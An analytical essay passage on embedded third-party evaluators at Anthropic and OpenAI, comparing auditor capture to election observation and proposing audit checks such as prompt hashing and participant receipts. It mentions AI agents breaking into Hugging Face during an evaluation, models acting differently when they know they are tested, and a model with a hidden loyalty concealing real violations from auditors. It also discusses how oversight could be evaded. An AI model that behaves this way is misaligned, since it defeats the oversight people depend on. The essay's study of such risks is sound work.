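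A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which looks for models that work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who selects** | Anthropic chose METR and agreed to take six of its staff | OpenAI chose the four organisations, and must approve each person Transluce sends |
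| **Who pays** | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |
| **Access** | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Selected models, records and staff for each project |
| **Redaction and delay** | Anthropic cannot block a report but can remove set kinds of information | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and for time before publication |

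Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the access it gives METR, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work for its competitors and could leak the design by accident, but that it will share architectural details when they bear on a risk. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, but Anthropic has the final say on whether something belongs to a protected category. Other evaluators get less access, and at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what they see and must approve what they publish.

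OpenAI's terms vary by project. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December 2026, on OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce itself says this falls short of employee-like access. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report and can hear complaints.

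Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

The right to delay publication is harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If the finding is a security hole, the delay protects everyone. But a company could also use the time to change a prompt back, prepare excuses, or release the product before the criticism appears. An auditor of the instruction channel could address this by publishing the date it reported each problem.

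Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots do not keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers making the same complaint. The shortfall may be temporary, since OpenAI called the pilots a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in 2027.

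### What METR has published so far

METR has not behaved like a zombie monitor. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the company had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk by automating research. Among other things, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

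In October, METR agreed that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, but attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards. The following month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

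Three times, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. An honest auditor would do that if the risk really was low, but a slightly lenient one might do it even if it wasn't, so we can't tell from these reviews which kind METR is. A better test of its independence would come if METR believed a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

Access did reveal things that outsiders could not have known. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR found in the private version that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

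But readers could not check METR's own findings properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers, which is plausible. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was free to state its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers had to take its word for what that evidence showed.

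### How auditors could fail like election observers

An AI evaluator has a stronger reason to be lenient than most election observers do. The Carter Center could lose access to Venezuela and still work in dozens of other countries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that lost access to one of them would lose a quarter of its subjects, and the other three companies would know why it had lost access.

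Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues firmly that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the autumn assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That may be enough people to check one estimate, but it is far too few to follow every change to a model's rules, training and prompts.

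An AI company would be more likely to influence evaluators through the prospect of a job or an acquisition than through payments like those to Volontè. AI companies and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists, and the companies pay very high salaries, so an evaluator may hope for a job there, just as politicians in PACE could hope for work from Azerbaijan. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is evidence of its independence, but the possibility of a purchase gives an assessor's shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with the company being assessed.

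Anthropic says evaluators should own none of its shares and not depend on it financially, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Friendship is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

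Anthropic breaks its own rule on money in one case, by paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better arrangement in the same announcement. Anthropic responds that no such fund exists yet. It is discussing whether non-profits such as METR could pay for some embedded work themselves. That would avoid direct payment, but the non-profits would have to look for donors, much as the Carter Center does.

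A company that dislikes one evaluator's verdict could also look for another evaluator. AI companies have no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report, so two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from different evidence, and the public would struggle to tell which was right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. There is no evidence that any company has recruited a friendly auditor to contradict a strict one. Companies have had little reason to, since no embedded evaluator has yet told the public that a model was too dangerous.

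Tampering can move to steps that nobody audits, just as fraud in Ghana moved to unwatched polling stations. If an auditor of the instruction channel examined only the written rules and the prompts, a tamperer would use the training data instead. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late. Apollo's example is a July 2026 incident, much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The current pilots also have gaps. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for instance, covers only the company's largest training run of a particular kind.

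Auditors could limit this by choosing steps at random without warning. Suppose they examine two of the five steps each quarter, and someone tampers with one step all year. The chance that they examine that step at least once is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. They would still have to recognise the tampering, which is much more likely with a prompt than with a model's training.

A company can refuse outside auditors with little consequence unless its competitors admit them. The AI companies have behaved much as Hyde's signalling theory predicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI then admitted evaluators on narrower terms, which drew criticism, but less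 than a refusal would have. Governments make a similar choice when they invite election observers and then cap their number.

### Proposals for more independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest is a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An audit of an instruction channel would need to be near the top, because the company's own leaders might be the ones tampering with it.

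The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum working conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI, including which requests for access OpenAI refused. If every auditor did this, readers could discount a favourable report from an auditor who saw very little, just as they can discount one from an election mission that watched seven vote counts. A company could still choose the least demanding auditor that met the standard.

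Gujarat's experience suggests going further, with an outside body that assigns auditors at random and pays them from a pooled fund. Anthropic has called for pooled funding but not random assignment. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations have the skills, and some of those already work with several companies at once. The outside body could still assign individuals within those organisations and rotate them before they became too friendly with company staff.

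In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She would rather see more of the evidence made public so that the methods can improve. Her objection applies less to most of the instruction channel, because there is a definite answer to whether a company used the prompt it had approved or counted every answer it received.

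### Checks that election observers cannot make

An election mission sees only a small share of the vote counts, but an auditor's computer can check every prompt an AI receives. Suppose someone adds a secret instruction to one conversation in 100,000, perhaps to target a few politicians. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including an altered one. A program that compares the instructions in every conversation with the approved text will find every altered conversation.

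The company can also make its rules hard to alter in secret by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version. This is a short code calculated from the file with a standard formula, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. The auditor applies the same formula to the file the AI is using. If the two codes match, the file is the approved version.

All this depends on where the files and logs come from. An AI company could hand over logs it had downloaded and edited beforehand, a risk familiar from Kenya's election servers. It could also show its auditor one computer that runs the approved prompt while thousands of others do not. Auditors would need to choose which running systems to check, collect the records directly from them, and store copies elsewhere as those systems write them.

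Venezuela's tally sheets suggest another safeguard. Each person who contributes to an AI's rules could get a coded receipt, and the company could publish all the answers under those codes. Suppose 100,000 people take part and the company drops 1,000 of their answers. If only 500 randomly chosen participants look up their answers, the chance that at least one of them finds an answer missing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The public could then catch the company in a lie even if the auditor had been bought, because hundreds of participants would hold the proof. Receipts would not reveal fake participants or a biased invitation list.

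### Auditors who depend on the AI

Nobody can read millions of conversations or training examples, so auditors will need AI to do most of the reading. METR has already done something similar. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the autumn assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. This was a sensible way to save time when estimating research speed. But if METR had been looking for a hidden loyalty in those models, it would have been relying on them to analyse evidence about themselves.

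An auditor can test its AI assistant by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the assistant reports. This measures ordinary mistakes well, but it is a weaker test of a model with a hidden loyalty, which might report every planted violation and leave out the few real ones that mattered. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, so a good score may not carry over to real audits.

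Using models from several companies would help. If each of two models misses 10% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably make many of the same mistakes, and the real figure would be higher. For the simplest checks, such as comparing two prompts, auditors should use ordinary programs that contain no AI.

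Auditors would be much worse off with a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person. Azerbaijan's lobbyists had to work out which politicians wanted money and which wanted friendship or a role in diplomacy. A superintelligent system might work out what each auditor wants in minutes by reading everything they had written, then find the argument most likely to persuade them. Nobody has seen this happen. Auditors could refuse to talk to the system and work only from stored records, but they would still be talking to the company's staff, who use the system every day.

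Even a candid report has little effect unless somebody acts on it. Maduro stayed in power after the Carter Center's verdict until a stronger country eventually removed him. If one company's AI system gave it an overwhelming economic or military advantage, there might be no stronger party left to act on an auditor's report. The company would also have less reason to invite an honest auditor, because it might not need anyone's support.

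### Can auditors avoid capture?

Auditors of an instruction channel might stay independent more easily than election observers, because their work could leave less to judgement. No one can prove a captured observer wrong for calling a bad campaign acceptable, but anyone with a copy of the true prompt log can expose an auditor who certifies a false one. A company could therefore give the same records to three or four teams from different organisations, paid from a fund the company cannot control. To hide tampering, it would have to corrupt all of them, along with any employee who knew and might talk. ODIHR seems to have resisted Azerbaijan with weaker protection. AI companies also need customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, so they have something to lose from a bad report.

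The case against their independence is that the company controls nearly everything the safeguards depend on. It decides whether to admit auditors, owns the computers that produce the records, and employs the people who can explain them. If it objects to a report, it can end the arrangement with few consequences. Legal powers would not guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues before she lost her job in 2012. In the recordings, some of them sounded reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for criticising Goldman. AI evaluators lack even the public salaries and legal authority that bank examiners have.

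The optimists are probably right about four of the five steps, at least for AI systems of roughly today's abilities. Input, totals, written rules and prompts all leave records that several teams can compare, and most of the protections already exist in Gujarat's auditing rules or in the evaluators' contracts. Training is harder to audit because finding a hidden loyalty still takes judgement, deep access and some luck, so a dishonest company would have good reason to move its tampering to that step.

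The pessimists have the better argument about superintelligence, since independent auditors are of little use against a company that no longer needs anyone's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI can currently ask their evaluators to leave. Governments would have to give auditors a legal right of entry, and themselves the power to halt a system, before any company stopped needing approval.
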